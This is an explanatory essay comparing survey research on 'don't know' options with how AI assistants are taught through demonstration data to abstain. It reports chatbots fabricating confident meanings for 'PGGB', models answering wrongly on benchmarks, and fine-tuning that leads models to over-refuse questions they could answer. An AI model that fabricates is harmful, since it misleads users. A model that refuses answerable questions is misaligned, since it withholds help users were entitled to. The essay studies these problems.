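# Teaching AI assistants when to say "I don't know": demonstration data and the survey evidence on don't-know options

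## Abstention in questionnaires and in assistants

Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer because one lacks the knowledge, information or opinion to do so. A survey respondent abstains by ticking "don't know", and an AI assistant abstains by replying that it does not know. Both can err through fabrication, which means giving a substantive answer without the knowledge or opinion it implies, or through over-refusal, which here means abstaining on a question they could have answered correctly. Survey researchers have studied both errors for decades, mostly by changing a question's response options and comparing the answers. People who train AI assistants face the same errors when they write the example answers that teach an assistant when to decline.

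### The don't-know option

A don't-know option is an explicit response choice such as "don't know", "no opinion" or "not sure". Questionnaire designers have long disagreed about whether to include one. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) summarise both sides in *Position*. Some researchers believe that the option lets respondents skip thinking about the issue, a shortcut known as satisficing. Others hold that having no opinion is a valid response, and that making respondents give an opinion anyway worsens the data.

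Researchers usually test the effect of a don't-know option with a split-ballot experiment. They randomly divide a sample into halves and give each half a different version of the same question. The random split should make the halves alike in other respects, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the versions, plus some random noise. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* gives the same reasoning for survey experiments in general.

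Pew Research Center ran several such experiments on online panels in the United States and Australia. In one, American respondents rated their confidence in Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. Among the half without a don't-know option, 34% had some confidence in him and 42% had not too much. Those shares were 14 and 17 points lower among the other half, who could also choose "Never heard of this person". The shares with a lot of confidence and none at all hardly differed. Australians showed a similar pattern when they rated Chinese universities. Without a "Not sure" option, 47% called the universities average, compared with 33% when the option was available.

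The missing 31 points in the Modi question look like fabricated answers, since someone who has never heard of a politician cannot have a moderate amount of confidence in him. The university question is harder to interpret, because a respondent may have a vague but real impression of Chinese universities and still tick "Not sure" to save effort. A split ballot measures how many answers changed, but it cannot by itself distinguish respondents who had no opinion from those who withheld one. Pew Research Center favoured offering the option in its future online surveys, reasoning that respondents can then express their opinions more precisely. *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, which describes an American experiment of the same design with eight political questions, adds that leaving the option out matters most where information is scarce, because less knowledgeable groups then answer more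 at random and distort the measured support for a policy.

### How an assistant learns to answer and to decline

The assistants are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers first train them on huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains how this stage leads to fabrication. The training text isn't labelled true or false, so the model learns what fluent language looks like. A large model learns to spell because spelling follows consistent patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. If the training text hardly mentions that birthday, the model will still complete a sentence about it with a plausible date.

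In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

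After pretraining, developers often use supervised fine-tuning to shape the model's behaviour. They collect demonstrations, each consisting of an example prompt and a good answer, and train the model further to imitate those answers. An abstaining demonstration pairs a question with a reply such as "I don't know". Training adjusts the model's internal weights rather than storing replies to look up, so similar replies become more likely even on prompts that are not in the set. Developers rely on this because they cannot write a demonstration for every question a user might ask, but it also means that the model may reply "I don't know" where nobody wanted it to.

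*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have typically built such sets. The researchers ask the model the training questions, find which ones lie beyond its knowledge boundary (the division between what it can and cannot answer reliably), and label those with "I don't know". The probing is expensive, and the labels fit only the version of the model they probed.

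The results are mixed. *Know Your Limits*, a review by Wen, Yao and colleagues of research on abstention in language models, cites several teams whose models abstained better after fine-tuning on this kind of data. It also cites teams who found that the training made models refuse more questions that they should have answered.

### Four outcomes and two measures

A question with a right answer can end in four ways:

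- a right answer;
- a wrong answer;
- a warranted abstention, where the answerer declines and could not have answered correctly;
- an over-refusal, where the answerer declines and could have.

Opinion questions do not fit this scheme directly, because nobody can mark a respondent's confidence in Modi as wrong. The closest equivalent to a wrong answer is a nonattitude, which is an opinion reported by someone who has no opinion on the subject.

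Two measures summarise the outcomes. Coverage is the share of questions that receive a substantive answer. Selective accuracy is the share of those substantive answers that are correct. With R right answers, W wrong answers, A warranted abstentions and O over-refusals:

coverage = (R + W) / (R + W + A + O)

selective accuracy = R / (R + W)

Wen and colleagues list selective accuracy as "reliable accuracy", and many papers report its complement, the error rate among answered questions, as "risk". *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it, given that both errors and rejections are penalized.

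Suppose someone knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume any attempt at the other 40 is wrong. The table compares three ways of handling the questions.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Warranted abstentions | Over-refusals | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Perfect abstention | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
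| Loose abstention | 45 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 50% | 90% |

Loose abstention raises selective accuracy from 60% to 90%, but the number of right answers falls from 60 to 45. Selective accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because it excludes over-refusals from its denominator. An answerer who gets one easy question right and declines the other 99 has a selective accuracy of 100%. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a model that refuses everything makes no mistakes but is useless. Coverage alone is no better a guide, because someone who answered a random 50 of the 100 questions would match the loose abstainer's coverage with about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

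Coverage and selective accuracy together don't show how many known answers were withheld. A coverage of 50% with a selective accuracy of 90% fits both the loose abstainer, who knew 60 answers and withheld 15 of them, and an answerer who knew only 45 and gave them all. To tell them apart, a tester has to learn what each would have said if abstaining had not been possible. This is fairly easy with a language model, because the tester can ask the question again and tell the model to guess. A person who has just ticked "don't know" remembers doing so, which is one reason survey researchers compare random halves of a sample.

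Comparisons between models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, and the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models' selective accuracy at equal coverage.

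Whether loose abstention is better than answering everything depends on how harmful a mistake is. It avoids 35 wrong answers but gives up 15 right ones, which is worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not in a pub quiz. The confidence threshold, meaning how confident an answerer should be before answering, also depends on that harm.

Real models show similar trade-offs. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* treats "not attempted" as an outcome separate from right and wrong. On this test, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Coverage thus fell from 99% to 48%, and selective accuracy rose from 24% to 46%. Wrong answers fell by 49 points and right answers by only two, which looks like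 a far better trade-off than the loose abstainer's. But these are different models, so the two-point drop doesn't measure over-refusals. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the newer model became more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that it had abstained on some questions it could get right, by knowledge or by luck.

Models still differ widely in how they balance answering against abstaining. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46. This implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong and about 10% are abstentions or partial answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon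 has the highest net score, 54, and gives wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it does not get right. This implies roughly 59% right answers, 5% wrong answers and the rest abstentions or partial answers. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. If partial answers count as abstentions, Claude Fable 5.1 has a coverage of about 90% and a selective accuracy of about 76%, against about 63% and 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test a year earlier, the best model scored only slightly above zero. Scores have risen well above that level even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

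### Reasons for declining

Assistants also make safety refusals, in which they decline a request because an answer could do harm, even if they know the answer. For example, an assistant that knows how to synthesize a nerve agent should still not explain it. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether the reason is ignorance, safety or something else, but they distinguish these reasons by considering a request from three perspectives.

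A model may have reason to abstain because a question is unanswerable, because the model can't answer it, or because the model shouldn't. Unanswerable questions may be ambiguous, leave out information that an answer would need, or ask for something that nobody could know. Other questions have a good answer, but it is missing from the model's training data or the model gets it right only occasionally. Wen and colleagues place requests that threaten safety, privacy or fairness in the third group, questions the model shouldn't answer.

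They also put this in a formula. For a request x and a possible response y, a(x) is how answerable the request is, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the response, and h(x, y) is how well the request and response accord with human values. Each lies between 0 and 1. If any of the three is 0, the system should abstain completely, and if all are 1, it should answer. Otherwise, the designer has to choose a rule that combines them, such as a weighted average or a cut-off, and the system may abstain partially, for instance by saying it doesn't know and then offering a guess.

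Questions about the assistant's own opinions are hard to place in this division. Wen and colleagues put them under human values, because asking them treats the model as a person. A survey respondent who has no opinion on a tariff and says so is abstaining in the sense used here. The assistant and the respondent can give the same reply, word for word, for different reasons.

People who write demonstrations can often tell from the request alone that it has no answer or that answering would be harmful, and declining is then correct for every model. Whether a model can answer, however, depends on the model. One of the test sets in the review by Wen and colleagues consists of questions about scientific papers from 2023, which appeared too late for the models that its creators tested. "I don't know" was the correct reply for those models, but using it as a demonstration for a later model trained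 on those papers would teach that model to over-refuse.

The example answers should teach an assistant neither to fabricate nor to over-refuse. With too few demonstrations of abstaining, the model keeps guessing, and with too many, or with demonstrations on the wrong questions, it declines questions it could have answered. Survey experiments are relevant because they vary the opportunity to abstain and record how the answers change. It is uncertain how far their results apply to assistants. A respondent may tick "don't know" to finish a questionnaire sooner, and it is not obvious that a language model has a similar motive.

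## Answers with no opinion behind them

Pew Research Center found that many more Americans expressed moderate confidence in Narendra Modi when the survey did not let them say they had never heard of him. The extra answers were probably nonattitudes, meaning answers with no opinion behind them, but that depends on what someone must have in mind for an answer to count as an opinion. Survey researchers have disagreed about this since the 1960s.

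### What counts as a nonattitude

In the strict sense, a respondent reports a nonattitude if they had no leaning before hearing the question and did not work out the answer from anything else they believe or want. For example, someone might say "agree" to a question about tariffs only because it was the first option. Someone who mildly prefers low tariffs, but would give up the preference after a minute of argument, has a weak opinion rather than a nonattitude. Someone who has never thought about tariffs, but reasons during the interview that tariffs would make shoes more expensive, constructs an opinion from an existing preference for cheaper shoes.

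These people may all give the same answer, but a researcher can try to tell them apart by asking again later. The first respondent's new answer should be unrelated to the old one. The second should usually take the same side, unless something has swayed them. The third should repeat the answer if they think of the price of shoes again.

Researchers have sometimes used the word "nonattitude" more loosely. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the early research, Tom Smith (1981) notes that the political scientist Philip Converse applied it to everything from having no belief at all to hasty judgments made during the interview. As Smith reads him, Converse apparently counted even people who had no earlier leaning but understood the question and formed a sincere view on the spot. It is unclear whether he also meant to include people who had some earlier leaning but only weak or confused thoughts. Smith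 argues for a continuum from nonattitudes through loose, changeable attitudes to firm ones.

### Converse's repeated interviews

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse used a panel study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He found that on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

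Answers from the first and third interviews, four years apart, matched about as well as answers given two years apart. This counts against the explanation that people had simply changed their minds, since drifting opinions should have made the answers match less well over the longer gap. Converse concluded that the public contained two groups, one with fixed opinions and one answering at random, which he called the "black and white" model.

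The model implies a surprising amount of guessing. Let s be the share of people with fixed opinions, and assume that everyone else picks either side with equal probability. Half of the guessers will then repeat their answer by luck, so

share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s)/2

If this share is 65%, s is 30%, and the other 70% are guessing. Even three matching answers would be weak evidence of an opinion, because a quarter of the guessers, or 17.5% of the sample, would give the same answer three times. They would make up more than a third of everyone who did so.

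These figures only illustrate a typical question. Converse tested the model most closely on whether the government should leave matters like housing and electric power to private business. He chose this question because it was abstract and little had happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. The model fit the answers almost perfectly, and he estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the question. It fit the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

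According to Smith's summary, Converse thought people answered at random to hide their ignorance, please the interviewer, or do what they thought an interview required. Some respondents had more or less told Converse that their answers were a courtesy to him, though this evidence is anecdotal. The random answers are more striking because respondents had been clearly invited to abstain. In 1956 the interviewers told them that not everyone was expected to have an opinion on everything, and asked whether they had one before asking what it was.

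Several critics blamed the questions instead. Christopher Achen, for example, argued in 1975 that most of the error came from vague wording, which can draw different answers from someone whose attitude has not changed. Converse found, however, that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question on that issue, approaching the stability of party loyalty. The wording was the same for everyone, but these people may have found it easier to work out what a vague question referred to, so the comparison does not entirely rule out vague wording as a cause.

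### Mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued instead that answers are unstable because most people have too many thoughts about an issue rather than none. They called any reason for favouring one side a "consideration", and argued that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. A respondent answers by averaging whichever considerations come to mind at that moment, and the ones they have thought about recently are more likely to come up.

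Their clearest example is a teacher in a 1987 survey. In May the teacher wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis, but in June wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers were sincere and changed the survey's totals.

For the survey, interviewers questioned 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. A random half answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main ideas in the question before answering. Between 36% and 48% of those who explained afterwards showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with about 75% of those who discussed the ideas first.

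Zaller and Feldman then checked whether ambivalent people gave less stable answers. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all favored the same side gave the same answer in both months, compared with 50% to 59% of those whose remarks were evenly balanced. This second group was small, with at most 11 people on any issue.

Guessing could also produce this result, since someone who guesses one way in May and the other way in June, inventing a justification each time, will give balanced remarks and unstable answers. The other half of the sample provides a fairer test because they made their remarks before answering. The link was weaker in that half, where 73% to 88% of people with one-sided remarks gave stable answers, compared with 54% to 63% of those with balanced remarks. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker link to errors in classifying the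 remarks, which were more common in that half.

Converse was led to his model by the finding that people's answers matched as often over four years as over two, but this finding fits both explanations. A person with a constant 80% chance of giving a liberal answer is also just as likely to agree with herself after four years as after two. A longer series of interviews could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose she gives four liberal answers and then a conservative one. On Converse's model, the switch means she was guessing all along, so her sixth answer is a coin toss. If she is instead drawing on mostly liberal considerations, her sixth answer will probably be liberal. Zaller and Feldman cite several studies in which people's answers varied around a stable personal average.

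Experiments with question order support the same conclusion. In one from the Cold War, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Random answers would not have shifted this much with the question order, so many people must have been responding to the idea of equal treatment.

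However, one prediction failed for the least politically aware respondents. People who think harder before answering should draw on more considerations and so give steadier answers, but these respondents gave less steady answers when they discussed the question first. Zaller and Feldman could not tell whether the discussion had disrupted their thinking, because only the other half of the sample was explicitly offered a way to decline. That option may have removed the people with the least stable views from that half.

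Given this evidence, random guessing is a poor general explanation for people's answers on familiar issues, though it may still explain some people's answers on abstract ones. A don't-know option loses no real opinions when people choose it instead of guessing, but it hides real, if conflicting, views when people with mixed considerations choose it. People who rate AI answers may be in either group.

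### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Nobody can have a prior opinion on an invented law. In the most famous case, a writer called Sam Gill asked people in 1947 about a "Metallic Metals Act". Gizmodo's *The Metallic Metals Act Shows People Always Bluffed About Politics* reports that about 70% chose one of the positions on offer, most often that individual states should decide. The figure is poor evidence, because when Gill published the result in *Tide* magazine he didn't disclose the size of his sample, how he chose it, or how hard he pressed people to answer. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked into the figure decades later and judged it apocryphal.

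Better-documented experiments produced lower figures. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and 33% took a side. The same year, Schuman and Presser reported a national experiment on two real but very obscure bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, on which 26% to 31% gave an opinion. It is possible, though unlikely, that a few of their respondents had heard of the bills. In both studies, the share giving an opinion fell to around 10% when interviewers first asked whether people had one.

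British results are lower still. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, turned Schuman and Presser's two titles into imaginary bills before Parliament. Only 15% took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% on the Agricultural Trade Bill, although the interviewers did not offer a don't-know option. They did offer "neither support nor oppose", and between a fifth and a quarter of respondents chose it. Sturgis and Smith suspect that many people used this middle answer to avoid admitting ignorance, so the British may not be more candid than Americans. In a British YouGov survey, 18% gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act 1975". Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that they divided evenly between repealing it and keeping it.

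Some results do not look random, though an even split does. Schuman and Presser found that opinions on their obscure bills correlated with confidence in the government, and respondents' stray remarks showed that they had a definite subject in mind. British supporters of the Monetary Control Bill outnumbered opponents by two to one, although the differences between parties were too small to rule out chance. Labour voters were significantly more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill, perhaps because they thought it was about aid and debt in poor countries, a prominent issue at the time.

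Sturgis and Smith found that people who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion on an invented bill, but that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to, so lack of knowledge was not the whole explanation. On the agricultural bill, the link with interest was stronger when the interviewer had asked about political interest first, perhaps because respondents then felt they had to live up to their answer. In the American studies, less educated respondents gave more opinions, but only when nobody had first asked whether they had one. Bishop and colleagues repeated their work in 1986 and found little or no relation between giving such opinions and a survey item meant to measure willingness to admit ignorance. A single item is a crude measure, but the result does not support the idea that people answer mainly to save face.

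### How strongly to invite abstention

An interviewer can wait for respondents to volunteer "I don't know", list it among the answers, or first ask a separate filter question, such as "Do you have an opinion on this?" According to Smith, explicitly inviting don't-know answers typically produced 20 to 25 more of them per hundred respondents in Schuman and Presser's experiments on ordinary political questions. The table gives some individual results.

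| Question | Form of invitation | No opinion without it | No opinion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing oneself between liberal and conservative, 1978 | Listed option | 4.7% | 22.4% |
| Three policy questions, 1987, least politically aware | Explicit option | 4% | 38% |
| The same questions, most aware fifth | Explicit option | 3% | 16% |
| Invented or obscure laws, 1980 | Separate filter question | 67–74% | about 90% |

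The rows do not show which form is stronger, because the questions differ. On the invented and obscure laws, most people declined to answer even without being invited to, so there was less room for an increase. The 1987 rows come from Zaller and Feldman's survey, where the people who weren't offered the option had also just discussed the issue, which may have given some of them something to say. Even so, the option had a much larger effect on people who knew little about politics.

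Every additional "don't know" is an improvement when a survey asks about an invented law, but on a real issue it may come from someone who has no opinion or, as the psychologist Jon Krosnick objected, from someone who has one and did not bother to give it. A filter also misses some people who have no opinion, since about one person in ten still gave an opinion on a law that did not exist.

Interviewers can also word a filter more or less strongly. "Do you have an opinion on this?" is mild, while "Have you thought enough about this to have an opinion?" suggests that a passing impression is not enough. In *"No Opinion"-Filters* (1989), Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz found that respondents took a strongly worded filter to mean that difficult questions requiring detailed knowledge would follow. Someone who expects such questions may well decline to give an opinion, even if the next question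 only asks whether they are for or against. Strong filters therefore produce more don't-know answers partly because they make people think they need to know more.

### Guessing from a title

Many of the people who answered questions about obscure bills seem to have inferred the contents from the title. Smith reconstructs the reasoning of someone who backed the Monetary Control Act. This respondent supported programmes to curb inflation, guessed that the Act was one, and so supported it. The view about inflation was real, but the Act dealt with bank regulation.

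The answer follows from something the respondent believes and wants, so it is not a nonattitude in the strict sense. It probably isn't random either, because the same person would likely read the title the same way next month, give the same answer, and pass Converse's test without knowing anything about the Act.

An answer given for a reason can still be a fabrication. "I support the Monetary Control Act" implies some knowledge of what the Act does, and the respondent has none. Learning that the Act regulates banks would remove the respondent's only reason for supporting it. Missing facts do not matter in this way when learning them would not change the answer. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes any minimum wage on principle and so can reject an increase without knowing the current rate.

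These answers can be defended in part, because people often have good reason to rely on titles. Someone who has never read a clean air act can be fairly sure that it concerns pollution. The interviewer has also presented the bill as real and asked for a simple verdict, which leaves respondents little room to explain their assumptions. The more reliably a title indicates a law's contents, the closer the inference comes to knowledge, and the less the answer overstates what the respondent knows. But "monetary control" was a poor guide, and people who were guessing had no way to tell.

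The respondent could have avoided fabrication without abstaining by saying, "If it's meant to bring down inflation, I'm for it." That answer gives an opinion and shows that it rests on a guess, but it doesn't fit a form with boxes for "support" and "oppose." Chatbots aren't limited to such boxes. Those that Kalai and colleagues asked about PGGB also built a plausible meaning from a few letters, and they could have presented it as a guess. Their answers would still have been wrong, but would not have implied knowledge that the models lacked.

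## Don't-know answers from people who could have answered

Jon Krosnick persuaded many survey organisations to leave out the don't-know option by arguing that it lets people withhold opinions they have. Withholding an opinion this way is the survey equivalent of an over-refusal by an AI assistant. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, offers no "don't know" option on opinion questions that people fill in themselves, though they can skip any question.

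### Satisficing theory

In a 1991 article, Krosnick argued that to answer an opinion question well, a respondent has to work out what the question means, search memory for relevant beliefs, combine them into a judgement, and match the judgement to one of the available answers. Someone who is tired or bored may do all this carelessly and settle for the first answer that seems acceptable. A respondent can also skip the memory search and the judgement altogether and give an answer that is easy to defend, such as "don't know" or the middle of a scale, or pick one at random.

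The theory gives three causes. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase. Krosnick combined them in a schematic formula:

likelihood of satisficing ∝ task difficulty / (ability × motivation)

The formula expresses the idea that the causes compound, though nobody can measure motivation precisely enough to calculate with it. A hard question should tempt a bored respondent to say "don't know" more than it tempts an interested one. Ability includes general thinking skill and practice in thinking about the topic. Motivation depends partly on interest in the topic, and it usually declines as an interview goes on.

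If the theory is right, a don't-know option should attract mostly people with little education, on hard questions and late in the questionnaire. Leaving it out should push some of them to think through an answer. But picking an answer at random is also a form of satisficing, so leaving out the option might only replace one shortcut with another. Researchers therefore learn little from counting the extra "don't know" answers. They have to check the quality of the answers people give when the option is missing.

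### Krosnick's three surveys

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) reports nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990.

In the first survey, Krosnick and colleagues measured how consistent people's answers were over time. As usual, more people abstained when offered a don't-know option. Consistency was .73 among respondents who had the option and .70 among those who did not. This similarity would mean little if leaving out the option had led only a few more people to answer, because even random answers from so few would hardly have lowered consistency. The researchers therefore simulated random answers from those extra people, and consistency fell to .59.

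Guessing would have such a large effect because guesses correlate with nothing. If we treat the figures as correlations and assume that one answer in five is a guess, the overall correlation drops to roughly four fifths of .73, or .58. The observed drop was .03, only about a fifth of the .14 drop in the simulation, which suggests that most of the extra respondents were not guessing.

Krosnick's case relies heavily on this simulation because it shows that the experiment could have detected random answers if there had been many of them. But like Converse's repeated interviews, the experiment cannot detect made-up answers that people repeat consistently. A stable answer is therefore evidence that someone did not answer at random, but it does not prove that they hold an opinion.

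The second survey was about the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Interviewers described a plan to prevent another large spill by having ships escort tankers, told respondents what it would cost their household in a one-time tax, and asked how they would vote on it. Some respondents were also given the option of saying they would not vote. With this option, 17.2% abstained, compared with 4.7% without it. The researchers varied the tax at random, which gave them another way to check the quality of the answers. People voting at random would ignore the price, so many such votes would have weakened the link between price and support. Krosnick and colleagues found that leaving out the option did not make people less responsive to the price.

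Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, including Krosnick, examined 622 of these interviews more closely in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (1998). Without the option, 68% supported the plan at a cost of $10 and 33% at $120. Across all prices, their figures imply support of about 53% without the option and 52% with it, counting everyone who abstained as not supporting the plan. The option raised abstentions by 11 points. If those extra abstainers would otherwise have chosen at random, support would have been five or six points higher without the option. Carson and colleagues concluded that most of them would have voted against the plan.

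This evidence is weaker than it looks. With about 300 people in each version, the difference in support has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so the data don't rule out random answers. And a person who can't decide whether a plan is worth the money may vote against it by default, without having an opinion on its merits. Unlike in ordinary opinion surveys, respondents also heard 20 minutes of information about the plan, and just before the vote the interviewer listed several reasons for opposing it. As Carson and colleagues point out, anyone who still voted in favour was probably sure of their answer.

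Over-refusals can bias a survey's result as well as reduce the number of opinions it collects. Among people who took a side, support was about 56% without the don't-know option and 63% with it, because most of those who chose the option would otherwise have been opponents. That difference could still be due to chance.

In the third survey, 29% abstained when the question offered a don't-know option and 6% when it didn't. People chose the option more often if they had little education or put little effort into the interview, and more often on later questions. Satisficing theory predicts all three patterns, but the first two have another explanation. People with less education tend to know less about politics, and people who make little effort may have no opinion because the subject doesn't interest them. The effect of question position is stronger evidence for the theory because people don't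 lose their opinions during an interview, though this assumes that the later questions were no more obscure than the earlier ones.

Gilljam and Granberg had tested the same idea on individual people in *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?* (1993). They used a Swedish survey with three questions about nuclear power, and only the first had a don't-know option. About 15% chose it, but only 3% or 4% failed to answer each of the other two. So most of the people who chose don't-know went on to give opinions on the same subject. Their two later answers correlated at .41, compared with .82 among people who had answered the first question. The later answers also matched how they voted in a referendum on nuclear power 76% of the time, compared with 94% for the others. These people had real leanings, since random answers would not have correlated, but their leanings were weaker than other people's.

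### The same test online

Respondents in all of Krosnick's experiments dealt with an interviewer. Most opinion surveys now take place online, and *Estimating public opinion from surveys* repeats the test there. The political scientists Mads Elkjær and Christopher Wlezien surveyed 4,810 American adults in late 2022. They asked all respondents whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half the option to answer "don't know". They told both halves that they could skip questions.

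People skipped a question 10 times in 19,240 when they had no don't-know option, and abstained 2,868 times, or 15% of the time, when they had one. Interviewers around 1990 accepted "don't know" from people who volunteered it, and a few percent did. Online, almost nobody abstains unless offered the option, as the table shows.

| Survey | Abstained with the option | Abstained without it |
|---|---|---|
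| Krosnick and colleagues, oil-spill vote | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Krosnick and colleagues, third survey | 29% | 6% |
| Elkjær and Wlezien, online | 15% | 0.05% |

Leaving the option out of an online form is therefore a stronger measure than the one Krosnick tested, because it also prevents abstentions by people determined enough to tell an interviewer that they did not know. Elkjær and Wlezien's survey later repeated some questions with the "don't know" option added or removed. One respondent first answered "don't know" about the federal estate tax, then had to choose a side, and asked the researchers to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

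The estate tax drew the most abstentions, 38.5%, followed by a cut in capital gains tax at 20%. The other six issues, including abortion and the minimum wage, drew between 6% and 13%. People who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics abstained about twice as often as those who correctly answered four or five.

Elkjær and Wlezien looked for evidence that these abstainers had no opinion by asking everyone who took a side how sure they were. Those who had been offered a don't-know option were more confident, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax. The researchers argue that satisficing would not cause this, since people who abstain out of laziness have no reason to be less sure than anyone else. But satisficing is most tempting when an answer takes work, and people are probably less sure of opinions that take work to form. The rise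 in confidence shows that unsure people abstained when they could, but some of them may still have had weak opinions.

Their more direct test uses the balance between support and opposition. If people without opinions pick a side at random, leaving out the don't-know option should move that balance towards 50–50. The average shift in that direction was only one percentage point across the eight issues, which could easily be chance, and the largest was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates. On this measure, Krosnick's conclusion still held online.

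The answers of the least informed 18% of respondents shifted more. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when there was no don't-know option, but when it was offered, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax, a difference of 10 points. The option also moved their answers by 7 points on abortion, 6 on an infrastructure bill and 5 on transgender military service, all away from an even split. It hardly moved the answers of the best informed on these questions. On abortion and infrastructure, offering the option reversed which group appeared more supportive. But on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, the least informed did not shift in the predicted direction. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that they may have been satisficing, or relying on whatever considerations came to mind.

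They also estimated how many would-be abstainers guess when they cannot abstain. Let m be support among people who take a side even though they could abstain, d the share of people who would abstain if they could, and g the share of those would-be abstainers who guess. Assume that the remaining would-be abstainers have real preferences, and that these are distributed like everyone else's. Support without the option should then be

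(1 − dg)m + dg/2

The closer this is to 50%, the larger g must be. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate g at 37% on average, 4% among the best informed and 73% among the least informed. By this estimate, most abstentions come from people who have a preference, but most abstentions among the least informed come from people who don't.

The 37% is very uncertain because it rests on the average shift of one point. Allowing for sampling error, that shift could be anywhere from zero to a little over two points, which would put g anywhere from zero to about 80%. The estate tax result also fits the model poorly. Among the least informed, 56% abstained on this question when they could. Even if all of them had guessed at random, support for keeping the tax would have risen only from 39% to about 45%, but it reached about 49%. Fewer than 200 of the least informed took a side when they could abstain, so the excess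 may be due to chance. Or the people without opinions may not have chosen at random, but leaned towards keeping the tax because it sounded safer.

### Middle answers and response times

Elkjær and Wlezien offered only two sides, so people without an opinion had to pick one. Many surveys also offer moderate answers. In Pew Research Center's experiments on Narendra Modi and Chinese universities, the extra answers people gave without a "Not sure" option were mostly moderate. Similarly, the share of Australians who rated Chinese entertainment as average fell from 40% to 27% when they could answer "Not sure".

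The balance between the two moderate answers about Modi barely changed. People with some confidence in him made up about 45% of the moderate group without a don't-know option and 44% with one, so moderate opinion leaned against him in both versions. But an analyst using the version without the option would have badly overestimated how many Americans had an opinion of him.

A Dutch experiment also found that people who would answer "don't know" choose the middle of the scale when that option isn't listed. In *Public opinion without opinions?*, van de Maat (2019) gave 5,728 members of an online panel one of four versions of the same 14 questions. The share of non-answers was 16% when "don't know" was both mentioned in the question and listed as an answer, 14% when it was only listed, 1% when people could only skip questions, and zero when they had to answer. On a seven-point scale about income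 differences, 20% or 21% chose the midpoint when "don't know" was listed, compared with 28% or 30% when it was not. That increase is large enough to account for everyone who had chosen "don't know" on that question.

van de Maat also timed the respondents. If people use "don't know" to get through a questionnaire faster, the versions that list it should take less time. They took slightly more. The average was 196 seconds with the option in both the wording and the list, 186 with the option only in the list, 183 with skipping and 181 with forced answers. van de Maat infers that people choose "don't know" after careful thought.

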